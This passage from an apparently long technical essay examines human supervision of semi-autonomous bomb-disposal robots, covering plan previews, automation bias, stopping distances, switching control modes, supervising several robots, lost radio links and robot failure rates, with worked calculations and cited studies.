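The prepared movements worked largely because teams knew the dimensions of the valves and doors in advance. A disposal team can also prepare movements for common door handles or its own X-ray panel, but it has no template for an unfamiliar IED.

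Moving an electrical plug from one socket to another was one of the less predictable tasks. Teams had a critical incident other than a fall or reset in 30% of their attempts, compared with 14% for pushing down a lever. Boston Engineering saw no team try to pick the plug up again after dropping it. A preview of the first grasp would not have shown where the plug might land. Before approving a lift, a disposal operator needs to know what the robot will do if the object slips.

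### When the preview repeats the planner's mistake

At the finals, some robots made the full grasping motion while the valve was beside the hand. Boston Engineering attributes this kind of error to robots losing track of their position as they moved while relying on an old 3D scan.

A preview drawn from that scan would have shown a good grasp, because the hand and the valve lined up in the model. The operator and the planner were relying on the same wrong information. Replaying the animation more slowly or from another side would not have revealed the error, since every view came from the same model. A wire missing from the model would also be missing from the preview.

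The preview also doesn't show how hard the gripper will press on an object. A simple arm controller drives the gripper towards a commanded position and pushes harder the further away it is. If the arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 5 newtons per millimetre, and a suitcase is 1 cm closer than the model shows, the gripper will press on it with 5 × 10 = 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg object, even though the preview shows it stopping at the surface. A force limit of 10 newtons would stop the push after about 2 mm, but the operator can't tell from the animation whether the robot has one.

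*Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023) describes two-way control systems in which an operator with haptic feedback may feel the force build up. During a preview, the robot touches nothing, so the operator can't feel that force. The control station should therefore display the force limit beside the animation, and the robot should enforce the limit once it starts moving.

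### Getting used to good suggestions

Some visible flaws get through because the operator has stopped looking for them. If 2% of plans are flawed, the operator sees an average of 49 good plans for every bad one, and approving quickly saves time on all 49.

Automation bias is excessive reliance on a computer's advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to watch gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students took the advice about 65% of the time.

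People can over-rely on robots even after seeing them fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room. Half of them saw it navigate badly on the way. When the corridor filled with artificial smoke and an alarm sounded, all 26 followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in.

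Neither experiment involved disposal specialists, who are trained to be suspicious and may do better, at least on the first few plans. But long experience with a reliable system could make them less cautious. In a 1993 flight-simulation study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people caught fewer of an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. A disposal team could mix flawed plans with good ones in training, so that rejecting a plan stays a normal part of the job.

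### How many flawed plans get through

The type of flaw matters, as a calculation shows. If 2% of plans are flawed and the operator catches 80% of those, 0.4% of all plans (2% × 20%) run with a flaw.

But this assumes that all flaws are equally easy to see. Suppose instead that half of them come from the world model, and that the operator catches only 10% of those but 90% of the rest. Then 1% × 90% = 0.9% of all plans run with an uncaught flaw from the world model, and 1% × 10% = 0.1% run with an uncaught flaw of another kind. In total, 1% of plans run with a flaw, two and a half times as many as before.

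If flaws are independent, the chance that at least one flawed plan runs during a call-out with 20 plans rises from about 8% to 18%. In practice, flaws may cluster, because one misplaced suitcase can introduce a flaw into every plan that involves it.

The next table starts from that 1% and changes one assumption at a time. The percentages are only illustrative.

| Change | Flawed plans that still run |
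|---|---|
| No change | 1.0% of all plans |
| The operator catches every flaw that does not come from the world model | 0.9% |
| The operator catches half the world-model flaws instead of 10% | 0.6% |
| The operator approves half the plans without looking | 1.5% |

Asking the operator to study the animation more carefully achieves little, since it mostly helps with flaws that are already easy to see. Giving the operator information that does not come from the model is more useful. Inattention can easily cancel out the benefit of either.

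### Four ways to make approval more reliable

The simplest remedy is to show raw video beside the model so that the operator can see where they differ. One team at the DARPA finals put cameras at its robot's knees, which let the operator compare the planned footsteps with the actual ones. According to Boston Engineering, its robot was the only Atlas humanoid that did not fall in the finals. Another team used a camera in the robot's free hand to correct the plug's position in the model. The remedy worked in both cases, though neither was a controlled test.

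Adding a display does not always help. In the MIT experiment, adding a 3D view to the copying method made people slower without significantly improving their accuracy, although they called it informative. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues suspect that adjusting the view while moving the replica arms was too complicated. This should be less of a problem during approval, when the robot is still and the operator's hands are free.

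A second remedy is to **state the plan's assumptions**. Next to the animation, the control station might list "scan 40 seconds old", "back of suitcase not seen" and "force limit 10 newtons", and draw guessed surfaces differently from measured ones. Boston Engineering lists separating known from estimated data among the challenges for future robots. At the finals, one team's virtual valve stayed on the screen after the operators had moved on to other tasks. It was only a distraction because they knew the course well, but someone in an unfamiliar building might mistake it for a real object. This example shows why labels are needed, but it doesn't show that they work. Operators might also click past a long list, so it should contain only assumptions that could change the decision.

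**Independent sensors** can find errors without relying on the operator's attention. If the model predicts that the suitcase is 30 cm from the gripper but a range finder on the gripper measures 22 cm, the software can block the plan. In the example above, a check that caught half of the world-model flaws the operator missed would reduce the total from 1% to 0.55%. The software has to compare the new reading with the model before merging it in. The combined displays that Norton and colleagues found helpful do not provide the same protection, because two views of the same merged data share its errors. The case for independent sensors is based mainly on this reasoning and on failures such as the missed valve, and the benefit would depend on how often both sensors are wrong together.

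The fourth remedy is to require **approval only at irreversible steps**, such as touching the suitcase, so that the operator can give each decision more attention. This follows from the tests for deciding which actions to delegate, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from people giving commands rather than approving previews. In *Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks*, Zhou, Cabrera and Wachs (2017) had ten engineering students use a surgical robot to move three rings across a pegboard. Working by itself, the robot averaged 61 seconds and 0.7 dropped rings per run. When a student ordered each action aloud, it averaged 77 seconds and 0.2 dropped rings. On a simpler cutting task, the robot was most accurate under computer control. Human involvement therefore seems most worthwhile on the difficult steps.

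Exploration may need very little human input. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) examines four one-hour runs in which a team of robots searched a cave. Operators intervened for only about two minutes on average, often to send robots to new areas, yet this helped the robots travel further and find more objects. Mistakes matter much less when searching a cave for objects than when handling a suspicious one, so the result supports requiring fewer approvals for driving but not for contact.

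Boston Engineering's guidelines instead recommend steady interaction to keep the operator involved. Someone who looks up only for the critical approval may not know how the robot got there or what has changed. For bomb disposal, it makes sense to drop approvals for routine driving but bring the operator back a few steps before the robot needs approval to touch anything, so there is time to study the live video.

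## Watching the robot work and taking over

After the operator approves a plan, the robot may still slip, meet something the scan missed or carry out the plan badly. The operator has to notice the problem and stop the robot or drive it by hand. But people lose track of what a machine is doing when they are not driving it, and the robot travels some distance before even a prompt stop command takes effect.

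### What the supervisor needs to know

At any moment, the operator should know what the robot is doing, why, what it will do next and which mode it is in. A robot inspecting a rucksack in an office might start to reverse because it is making room to turn, giving up on a blocked viewpoint or heading back to the entrance after losing track of its position. The video looks much the same in all three cases. The operator could distinguish them with a short message ("left side blocked, trying the right") and a line on the map showing the planned path.

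Without cues about what the robot is doing, the operator has to guess, which takes attention. *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation Between an Operator and an AI-Based Control* (Chiou, 2017) describes a pilot test in which 28 people guided a robot through a maze and pressed a button whenever a white dot appeared on the screen. Recordings and informal interviews suggested that people using the robot's self-driving mode missed more dots while trying to work out what it was doing.

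*Attune* (2026), which describes a tool for studying operators' attention, distinguishes continuous monitoring from waiting for alerts. An operator who waits for alerts can do other work, but won't have seen how each problem began. In bomb disposal, waiting for alerts may be good enough while the robot drives back along a cleared corridor, but the operator should watch continuously when the robot is beside a suspicious object.

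### How awareness fades

Researchers call an operator's knowledge of what is happening situation awareness, and its loss under automation the "out-of-the-loop" problem. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that can make decisions for its user. When the program failed, people with low awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept.

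Endsley and Kiris thought operators were less aware of the situation under automation most likely because they had gone from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Someone steering a robot constantly predicts where it will go and quickly sees whether the prediction was right, while someone only watching the same video can follow it without predicting anything.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber examined which parts of a task to automate. Automating the actions helped most while everything worked, but made it harder for people to recover when the automation failed. Supervised autonomy could have the same problem, because it usually automates the movements first.

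Bomb disposal is more forgiving than these computer tasks in one respect, because a tracked robot can usually stop and stay where it is while the operator studies the scene. A slow decision after the stop may therefore do little harm. The greater danger is that the operator notices a problem too late to stop the robot before it touches something.

### How far the robot travels before it stops

Suppose a robot is driving at 0.5 m/s when a hazard comes into its camera's view. The picture and the stop command together take 0.3 seconds to cross the radio link, the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the robot brakes at 1 m/s². It travels 0.5 × (0.3 + 1.5) = 0.9 metres before it starts to brake and another 0.5² ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.125 metres while braking, just over a metre in total.

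A gripper moving at 5 cm/s travels 9 cm in the same 1.8 seconds, even if it then stops instantly. A radio link with no delay would shorten this by only 1.5 cm, because most of the 1.8 seconds is the operator's reaction time.

The next table also shows what happens if the operator is looking elsewhere and takes five seconds to react, or if a sensor on the robot triggers the stop after 0.05 seconds. The gripper figures don't include braking.

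| Movement | Operator reacts in 1.5 s | Operator reacts in 5 s | Robot's sensor reacts in 0.05 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving at 0.5 m/s | 1.03 m | 2.78 m | 15 cm |
| Driving at 0.1 m/s | 19 cm | 54 cm | 1 cm |
| Gripper at 5 cm/s | 9 cm | 27 cm | 2.5 mm |
| Gripper at 1 cm/s | 1.8 cm | 5.3 cm | 0.5 mm |

Slowing the gripper near the device therefore makes it much easier to stop in time. For an attentive operator to stop it within 1 cm, it must move no faster than 1 cm ÷ 1.8 s, or about 0.56 cm/s. At that speed, the last 20 cm takes 36 seconds, which is an acceptable delay in most call-outs.

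Even a slow gripper can press too hard, though. In the earlier suitcase example, one extra centimetre of movement produced a force of 50 newtons, and a gripper moving at 1 cm/s covers that distance before an attentive operator can stop it. A force limit on the robot would act sooner than the operator could.

All of this assumes that the operator notices the hazard. *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reviews a US Army-funded experiment with robot vehicles in a scale model of an Iraqi city. When people did everything by hand, they detected possible hazards and stopped for them with 37% accuracy. Accuracy was 58% when the software detected objects and a person identified them. Full automation was the most accurate, at 67%, but still missed many hazards.

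The Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, built an automatic speed limit into its robots. *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) describes software that uses laser and sonar readings to calculate the highest speed from which the robot can still stop about 5 cm from an obstacle. The software then slows the robot in small steps, whatever the operator commands. With braking at 1 m/s², a robot driving at 0.5 m/s would have to start slowing about 17.5 cm from the obstacle, ignoring any delay in the sensors.

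The distances above can help a team judge which errors it can rely on a watching operator to catch and which it should prevent by setting limits before the robot moves.

| Error | Can a watching operator prevent harm? | Limit to set beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Heading for the wrong room | Usually, with metres to spare | The area the robot may enter |
| Driving towards a staircase | Only if they notice it more than about a metre from the edge | A no-go zone and a lower speed nearby |
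| Gripper drifting towards a suitcase | Only if it moves very slowly | A minimum distance and a speed limit |
| Gripper pressing on a suitcase | Seldom, because force does not show on video | A force limit |
| Gripper catching a thin wire | Hardly ever | No automatic movement where wires are likely |

These limits depend on the accuracy of the robot's sensors. If the robot's estimated position is off by 20 cm, for example, it can go 20 cm into a no-go zone without detecting the mistake. The team should make the zone larger to allow for this.

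### Switching control during a task

Operators cannot always give the robot their full attention. Chiou gives the example of an operator who has to stop driving it to brief the bomb-disposal commander. The UK Ministry of Defence and its research arm, Dstl, funded his doctoral work on whether switching between teleoperation and self-driving helps in such situations.

In the main trial of his thesis, 23 people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. Each person completed the course by teleoperation, by self-driving and with a button to switch between the two. Artificial sensor noise made self-driving worse in one stretch. In another, the operator had to compare pairs of 3D shapes on ten cards, which made teleoperation worse.

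In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) then let software switch control too. The software compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed an expert planner would expect, and could change the mode if the robot fell too far behind. Sixteen people from the first trial tested this in the same maze. In another test, 12 people used a real robot to search offices in a university building for toy "victims" and hazard signs. A box partly blocked one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and one office had weak Wi-Fi.

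| Trial | Control | Average time | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 23 people | Teleoperation | 430 s | 2.43 |
| | Self-driving | 484 s | 0.61 |
| | Operator switches | 414 s | 0.57 |
| Same maze, 16 people | Operator switches | 419 s | 0.63 |
| | Software switches | 392 s | 0.81 |
| | Either can switch | 374 s | 0.38 |
| Real building, 12 people | Teleoperation | 366 s | 0.25 |
| | Operator switches | 328 s | 0.08 |
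| | Either can switch | 350 s | 0.08 |

The evidence for letting the operator switch modes is fairly strong. In both trials that compared this with teleoperation, people finished faster when they could switch, and they also reported less workload. In the first trial they saved only 16 seconds but had about three-quarters fewer collisions. Most collisions under teleoperation happened when people tried to drive and compare shapes at the same time.

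The case for letting the software switch control modes, as well as the operator, is weaker. In the second maze test, people were faster and reported less workload when both could switch. But the operator-only figures came from the same people's runs seven months earlier, so practice may explain the improvement.

The trial in the real building rotated the order of the methods to avoid this problem, and the advantage disappeared. When either the operator or the software could switch, times did not differ significantly from those with teleoperation or operator-only switching. Chiou and colleagues attribute this to conflicts over control between the operator and the software. Runs with more switches by the software also took longer, but the switches may not have caused the delay, since the software intervenes when progress is already slow.

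For bomb disposal, it makes sense to let the operator decide when to switch control and have the software only suggest a change. These trials tested driving, mostly with students in their early twenties, and none involved an arm or an explosive hazard. Software that took over the arm because progress was slow could interrupt an operator who was moving slowly on purpose.

### When the operator and the robot fight for control

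The Idaho laboratory had run into the same conflict years earlier. Its robots had a manual mode, a "safe" mode in which a person drove and the robot prevented collisions, a "shared" mode in which the robot drove but accepted corrections, and an autonomous mode. In a preliminary experiment, a robot in shared mode would start freeing itself when it got stuck, while the person was still trying to steer. Bruemmer, Few and their team changed the software so that the robot asked permission first.

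In the next test, 107 visitors to a science exhibition used safe and shared modes and had 60 seconds to find five objects, including a simulated explosive device. They performed better when the robot drove itself. Their average age was 14 and nobody could practise beforehand, so the result mainly shows that self-driving helps complete beginners. A minute is also too short to show whether supervisors' attention would fade. A later experiment found benefits in a more complex setting where several operators shared the work.

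Operators' understanding of the robot seems to matter as much as its abilities. *Supporting Complex Robot Behaviors with Simple Interaction Tools*, by Bruemmer, Gertman and colleagues, reports that in an early Idaho experiment, participants who understood and trusted the robot's behaviour did much better than with teleoperation, while those who found its initiative confusing did worse. Adding autonomy could therefore reduce a disposal team's performance if the operators cannot predict what the robot will do.

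Operators can interfere too much as well as too little. In another simulation that Barnes and colleagues review, software chose how a robot should respond to pedestrians in its path. One group of participants had to approve each choice, while a second group had to respond only if they wanted to override it. The second group did better overall, partly because people in the first group tended to second-guess software that was usually right.

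This is another reason to drop approvals for routine driving, but a poor reason to drop them for the gripper, because the operator may need to override a movement after the gripper has reached the device.

### How expertise changes intervention

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, researchers studied when people step in by having 27 participants supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had some robotics knowledge and five were experienced. The robot followed a recorded run in which it got stuck or made an inefficient choice, so everyone saw the same events. Each participant could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, and the researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

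Novices intervened earlier than the intermediate and experienced groups, often as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall. Experienced people waited longer to see whether the robot would recover, and placed waypoints that led it away from the trouble. The robot explored more ground after interventions by the experienced and intermediate groups than it did alone, but novices' interventions made no significant difference.

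Human help was not always useful. In the third tunnel, the robot did better by itself. Its real mistake there was to take a long route it had already explored when a shorter, unexplored one was available, and only a few people noticed. It is easy to see that a robot has stopped, but people can tell that a moving robot has chosen badly only if they know what it is trying to do.

Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 people who gave confidence ratings, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced people 6.8 and the intermediate group 4.2. Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help, so a good control station should support help requests as well as having a stop button.

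The sample was small, especially the experienced group. The timing analysis also appears to treat the 108 runs as independent, although each person supervised four of them. If so, the differences between groups are less certain than they look.

In an empty tunnel, a supervisor can reasonably wait for the robot to recover, because the delay only takes time. Beside a suspected bomb, the robot's attempts to free itself could move the device. A specialist who is experienced with bombs may still be a novice at predicting what the robot will do, so training should teach supervisors when to let it try again and when to stop it immediately.

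### Getting the controls back

A takeover can cause an accident, because an operator surprised by an alarm may grab the controls and correct the wrong problem. For most disposal robots, the safest takeover begins with a full stop. The control station can then show the last few seconds of video, the step that failed and the forces on the gripper before it accepts a new movement command.

The controls may also be in the wrong position when the operator takes over. Suppose a handgrip sets the position of the gripper, and the robot moves the gripper 20 cm while the handgrip stays still. If the control station then reconnects them directly, the gripper will start moving back to match the handgrip. To prevent this, the software can treat the current positions of both as the new starting point, so that the gripper moves only when the operator moves the handgrip. A motorised handgrip could instead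 move to match the gripper before the operator takes over. With an ordinary joystick, the software can block the handover until the stick is in the centre.

Another danger is that the operator mistakes which mode the robot is in. Pushing a joystick forwards might drive the robot in one mode and extend the arm in another. A well-known example from aviation is the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. According to a presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed, that is roughly four times the intended rate.

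The control station should make each change of mode hard to miss. Chiou's team used an alarm, a spoken message and an on-screen notice whenever the software switched control. Using all three may be too much if switches are frequent, but it would suit the rare moment when control of a disposal robot's arm passes to the operator. The display should also keep showing the current mode, since an operator may forget the announcement.

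Operators can also lose the skill they need to take over. If a specialist handles 100 tasks a year and takes over in one of every 20, they drive by hand only five times, probably in the hardest cases. Regular teleoperation practice would help, and so would exercises in which the instructor makes the automation fail without warning. Chiou had participants pass a driving test in every mode before his main trials, and a disposal team could repeat such a test every few months.

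Good manual controls remain important. Barnes and colleagues describe a trial in which nine people used a TALON to drive, search and handle objects in scenarios related to IEDs. They were significantly faster with a stereo 3D display than with a flat one. They also tended to be faster with a haptic controller, but that difference was not statistically significant.

In a trial that Dstl ran in an empty shopping unit, drones, a robot dog and wheeled vehicles had to find, sample and clean up simulated hazardous contamination. The British company Createc supplied software for a group of autonomous robots that operators could switch to remote control. These robots could also climb stairs, open car doors and use tools. Those skills are relevant to bomb disposal, although an accidental bump matters much less when spraying a contaminated wall than when handling a bomb. Dstl's account does not include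 how often operators took over, how long it took or whether anything went wrong during the handover.

### How many robots one person can supervise

One person can supervise several robots if each can work safely for long periods without help. At the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US military contest for underground search robots, the University of Colorado's Team MARBLE used two wheeled robots and two robot dogs. Biggie, Rush and colleagues report in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) that one person supervised all four in a one-hour run and that the team finished third.

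The supervisor took direct control only for the four launches and five later interventions. If all four robots had run for the full hour, the later interventions would average one per 48 minutes of robot time. When a robot was in radio contact, the supervisor could see its status, goal and planned path. The supervisor also checked the robots' object reports before submitting them.

One person could supervise several robots in the contest because the robots mostly explored and looked for objects such as backpacks. A reported location scored if it was within 5 metres of the object. A gripper beside a bomb may have to be accurate to within a centimetre, so the same person could not safely supervise four arms at work.

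Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can run at once. In the earlier estimate, it is five if each robot needs a minute of attention and then works alone for four. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the idea to Olsen and Goodrich and cites earlier work in which one operator commanded between eight and twelve robots.

But an operator returning to a robot first has to work out what has happened. If that takes another minute, each robot needs two minutes of attention and fan-out falls from five to (4 + 2) ÷ 2, or three. A clear display can shorten that time and so let one person supervise more robots, even if the robots are no more capable.

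*Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) describes a related measure, robot attention demand, which is the fraction of time the operator spends interacting with a robot. If five robots each need attention 20% of the time, their needs add up to all of the operator's time. If those needs are independent, there is a 26% chance (1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴) that at least two robots need help at any given moment, in which case at least one must wait.

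When robots need less help, their requests overlap less often. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measures how much help a robot arm needed while learning four tasks, then estimates that ten such robots would occupy one operator 8.5% to 30.8% of the time. It warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts could come at once. At the highest figure, each robot needs help about 3% of the time, so two or more would need it at once about 4% of the time if the requests were independent. They might not be in a real building, where one radio failure or cloud of smoke could affect all the robots at once.

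Better alerts and software assistants can help with driving. Barnes and colleagues describe RoboLeader, a program that suggested new routes for the operator to approve when robots met unexpected obstacles. With it, people re-routed up to eight simulated robots faster than they could by hand. In a second experiment, people scanned for targets better when the program gave false alarms than when it missed problems, because they could check false alarms quickly on a map but had to keep looking for missed problems. Too many false alarms could still lead them to ignore the alerts.

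Making a robot wait for the operator's attention is acceptable if it has stopped in an empty corridor, but much less so if it is still moving. An operator who looks at four screens in turn for five seconds each leaves every robot unwatched for 15 seconds at a time, and a robot driving at 0.5 m/s covers 7.5 metres in that time. A reasonable rule for a disposal team would be to let one person supervise several robots searching separate areas, and to stop the others whenever one is about to touch a suspicious object.

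## Planning for lost radio links and breakdowns

A supervisor can stop a robot only while the radio link works and the robot still responds. If the link fails, the robot follows its lost-link behaviour, a response set in advance. A broken part may prevent the robot from carrying out commands even when the link works.

### Why signals fade indoors

Engineers measure the weakening of a radio signal in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB cuts its power to a tenth, so a signal that has lost 80 dB arrives with a hundred-millionth of its original power. Kimble, Candell and Saidi (2019), in *A Test Method for Measuring Response Robot Performance Under Attenuated Radio Conditions*, estimate the loss with a standard formula:

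L = 20 log₁₀(f) + 10n log₁₀(d) − 28

Here f is the frequency in megahertz, d is the distance in metres and n depends on the surroundings. At 2.4 GHz, a frequency Wi-Fi also uses, n is 2 in the open, 3 in an office and 3.7 in a cluttered industrial building. The signal loses 80 dB over 105 metres in the open, 22 metres in the office and 12 metres in the industrial building.

Walls and corridors reflect the signal, and the reflections can cancel each other out. The standards body ASTM lists this among the reasons that robots' radios work poorly in buildings. At 2.4 GHz the wavelength is 12.5 cm, so a robot can lose contact in one spot and regain it a few centimetres away.

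Radio performance is less predictable in tunnels. In *Challenges for deploying man-portable robots into hostile environments*, Bruch, Laird and Everett describe testing a small US Army tunnel robot in 2000. In the open, its range was only about 90 metres with the standard antenna, mainly because the robot's antennas sat so close to the ground. The radios worked better inside tunnels, where metal in the walls guided the signal, even round corners. All those tunnels were corrugated steel or reinforced concrete, so a brick cellar might not guide the signal in the same way.

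Other transmitters can drown out a signal that would otherwise be strong enough. Kimble and his team put robots' controllers in a box and added layers of foam to weaken the signal, while other tests were going on nearby. The ground robot did not respond to any command, even at the lowest level of added signal loss, which the team attributes to the surroundings. One drone could not do its task with 72 dB of added loss, while another still managed at 110 dB. A disposal team therefore needs to test its own robot in realistic places, because a maker's range figure for a clear line of sight is a poor guide to the robot's range in a stairwell.

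### Cables, relays and smaller messages

A cable avoids most of the problems of a radio link. DOT&E's *E-IBCT SUGV*, a 2010 report from the Pentagon's operational test office, recommends adding one to the SUGV, a small tracked robot from the maker of the PackBot. The cable would extend the robot's range and let soldiers pull it out of confined spaces. But friction weakens the pull at each corner. If a cable bends round two right-angled corners with a friction coefficient of 0.4, only e^(−0.4π), or 28%, of the pull reaches the robot.

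A relay is an extra radio, left on the floor or carried by another robot, that passes the signal on. In the office example, doubling the range takes 2³ = 8 times the transmitter power, so a relay halfway along may work better than a stronger transmitter. However, if both halves of the route share a channel, the relay has to repeat every message on that channel, which roughly halves the data rate.

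Sending less data helps too, because a receiver needs a certain amount of energy for each bit. If the robot replaces a video stream of 2 megabits a second with 20 kilobits a second of map updates and still pictures, the link can tolerate a signal 100 times (20 dB) weaker. In the office, that would extend the range from 22 metres to about 100. Both figures assume the radio can trade speed for range perfectly. However, a 20-kilobyte photograph would take 8 seconds to send, which is too slow for anyone to steer a gripper safely.

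### Autonomy when nobody is watching

Mission-level commands need so little data that they could work where teleoperation is impossible. But the signal is often weakest deep inside a building or behind a metal door, where the team knows least about what the robot will find. If the robot carries on without contact, it is fully autonomous until the link returns, and the team cannot spot anything it misses, such as a wire.

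The Army engineers who used the tunnel robot did not even want collision avoidance. According to Bruch and colleagues, they wanted to move slowly, stop often and study the video for tripwires. Autonomy would have kept their robot moving during a dropout, but they needed to see what it was passing. For disposal work, it is better to use autonomy to bring the robot back into radio contact than to have it continue the inspection alone.

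### What the robot should do when the link drops

The robot can detect a lost link by checking for a regular message from the control station. If it is set to stop after half a second without a message, a robot driving at 0.5 m/s travels 25 cm before it starts to brake, and a gripper moving at 1 cm/s travels 5 mm. It makes sense for the robot to stop quickly but wait longer before doing anything else, because many dropouts are short.

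The U.S. Army's *Safe Operation of Mobile Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2010), a test procedure for remotely driven vehicles, treats the time a vehicle waits before responding to a lost link as programmable. On some vehicles, the response is programmable too. Testers weaken the signal until contact fails, then leave the vehicle alone for three minutes or 20% longer than the programmed wait, whichever is longer. The extra time may reveal behaviour missing from the documentation. The procedure does not cover autonomous vehicles, which can behave unexpectedly in many more ways.

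The next table compares five possible behaviours. "Freeze" means stopping every motor, while "hold the grip" keeps the gripper and arm powered so they do not loosen or sag.

| Behaviour | While driving | While holding a suspicious object | While touching the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Safe on level ground, but may strand the robot out of contact | Safe only if the gripper and arm lock without power | Safest, if the arm neither sags nor presses harder |
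| Hold the grip | Makes no difference with an empty gripper | Safest for as long as the battery lasts | Suitable if the gripper has already closed, with a force limit |
| Back out along the known path | Usually best after a pause | Brings a possible bomb towards the team | May pull a wire or tip the device |
| Finish the current step | Reasonable for a short drive to a clear spot | Only if the team has planned a safe way to put the object down | Unsafe, because nobody can see the effect |
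| Carry on | Only for looking, on ground already searched | Unsafe | Unsafe |

If the radio link drops while the robot is driving, the robot should stop, wait perhaps 30 seconds, and then reverse along its recorded path to the last place with a good signal. Sometimes reversing a few centimetres will be enough to restore the link. The robot should stay put if the way back has changed, for example because a door has swung shut. On a staircase, reversing down without a supervisor may be riskier than waiting.

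A lost link is harder to plan for when the robot is holding an object. The robot can carry back the team's own X-ray panel, but if it is holding a suspicious bag, it should stay still and keep its gripper closed. A gripper driven by a screw usually stays shut when the battery dies, but one that needs constant power may drop the bag. The plan for the lift should therefore include how long the robot can hold the bag and whether it may lower the bag on its own.

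When the gripper is touching the device, the force between them can change even if the arm keeps still. The springy arm described earlier pushes back with 5 newtons per millimetre, so a robot that settles 2 mm into gravel could press on the device with an extra 10 newtons. A force limit would let the arm give way. Retreating would pull on any wire the gripper has snagged.

No single default works for all three moments, since a robot that always freezes will get stranded and one that always backs out may drag the device with it. The default has to change during the task, so the robot may use the wrong one. If the gripper has caught a wire and the software hasn't detected it, the robot may use its driving default and back away. A cautious rule would be to assume the robot is touching the device from its final approach until the operator confirms that the gripper is clear.

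If the robot loses its radio link, it should cancel any firing command it has not yet carried out. When contact returns, it should also discard old movement commands and wait for the operator to take over.

Radio links often get worse before they fail, so the robot should slow down or stop as the video delay grows. *Integration of Advanced Explosive Ordnance Disposal Robotic Systems* (Hinton, Burck and colleagues, 2013) describes a US Navy test bed where engineers could deliberately delay messages and corrupt data to study the effect on a disposal robot.

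### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's ground robots operate over longer distances and against deliberate interference. According to Antena 3's *Ucraina pregătește 25.000 de roboți de luptă pe front*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the country's defence minister, calls communications the most important problem and the hardest to solve. Terrain blocks the signal more often for ground robots than for aerial drones, and a robot that loses its control channel either stops or becomes uncontrollable. Kirichenko (2026) writes in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* that ground robots are nonetheless harder to jam.

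In *Robot Tempur Otonom Dikembangkan* (2026), David Roberts, who heads robot maker ARX Robotics' British business, says people still drive most of these robots remotely. Some can follow a series of map points after losing contact. Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation platform, has opened funding for supply robots that can return to base without a link. Roberts expects mission-level autonomy within one or two years but says no company has yet deployed it in operations.

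The most ambitious example is a 20-kilometre supply run by Ukraine's "Lava" regiment. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser to make a 3D map. UA.News' *A Ukrainian ground drone carried out its first combat mission* reports that the robot drove 93% of the route by itself and a person took over for the other 1.4 kilometres. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* describes nearly 20 kilometres "without human intervention", but the UA.News account is more convincing because it is more specific.

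That result applies best to a disposal robot's return trip, when it already has a map of the way out. It gives little support for continuing into an unsearched room. A supply robot that stops under fire may be destroyed, so continuing is often safer. In an evacuated building, stopping usually causes only a delay, unless the device has a timer.

### How often robots break down

The best-known failure figures are over twenty years old. In *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, Carlson and Murphy (2003) followed 13 robots of seven models for two years. The robots operated for an average of 8 hours between failures (the mean time between failures, or MTBF) and were available for use less than half the time. If availability means the MTBF divided by the MTBF plus the average downtime, each failure put a robot out of action for an average of more than 8 hours.

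A year later, *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) reported a mean time between failures of 24 hours and 54% availability for 15 robots. On the same definition, that is still about 20 hours out of action per failure. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of rescue and military robots and found 6 to 20 hours between failures. The main cause varied between studies. Effectors, the parts such as tracks and grippers that act on the world, accounted for half the failures in one study, while the control system accounted for 54% in another.

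Many of these faults were minor. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) reports that people could repair two-thirds of the failures in two of the studies without leaving the field. In bomb disposal, though, even a five-minute repair may require a specialist to walk up to the device.

Official US tests suggest a large improvement since then, at least for one robot, the SUGV. In 2009, it could inspect suspected IEDs, but DOT&E's *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT)* criticises the robot's radio range and says its reliability was well short of the requirement. The manufacturer then stiffened the flippers and improved the software, circuit boards and camera. In a 2010 trial with an infantry battalion, the SUGV averaged 178 hours between failures that made it unusable, against a required 42. It was the only system in its programme that *E-IBCT* judged ready for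 combat units.

The average for less serious failures was also 178 hours, which suggests the trial recorded very few failures of any kind. If so, the true figure could be much higher or lower. The soldiers were also doing infantry missions, not disposal work. An easier engineering test two months earlier gave 339 hours.
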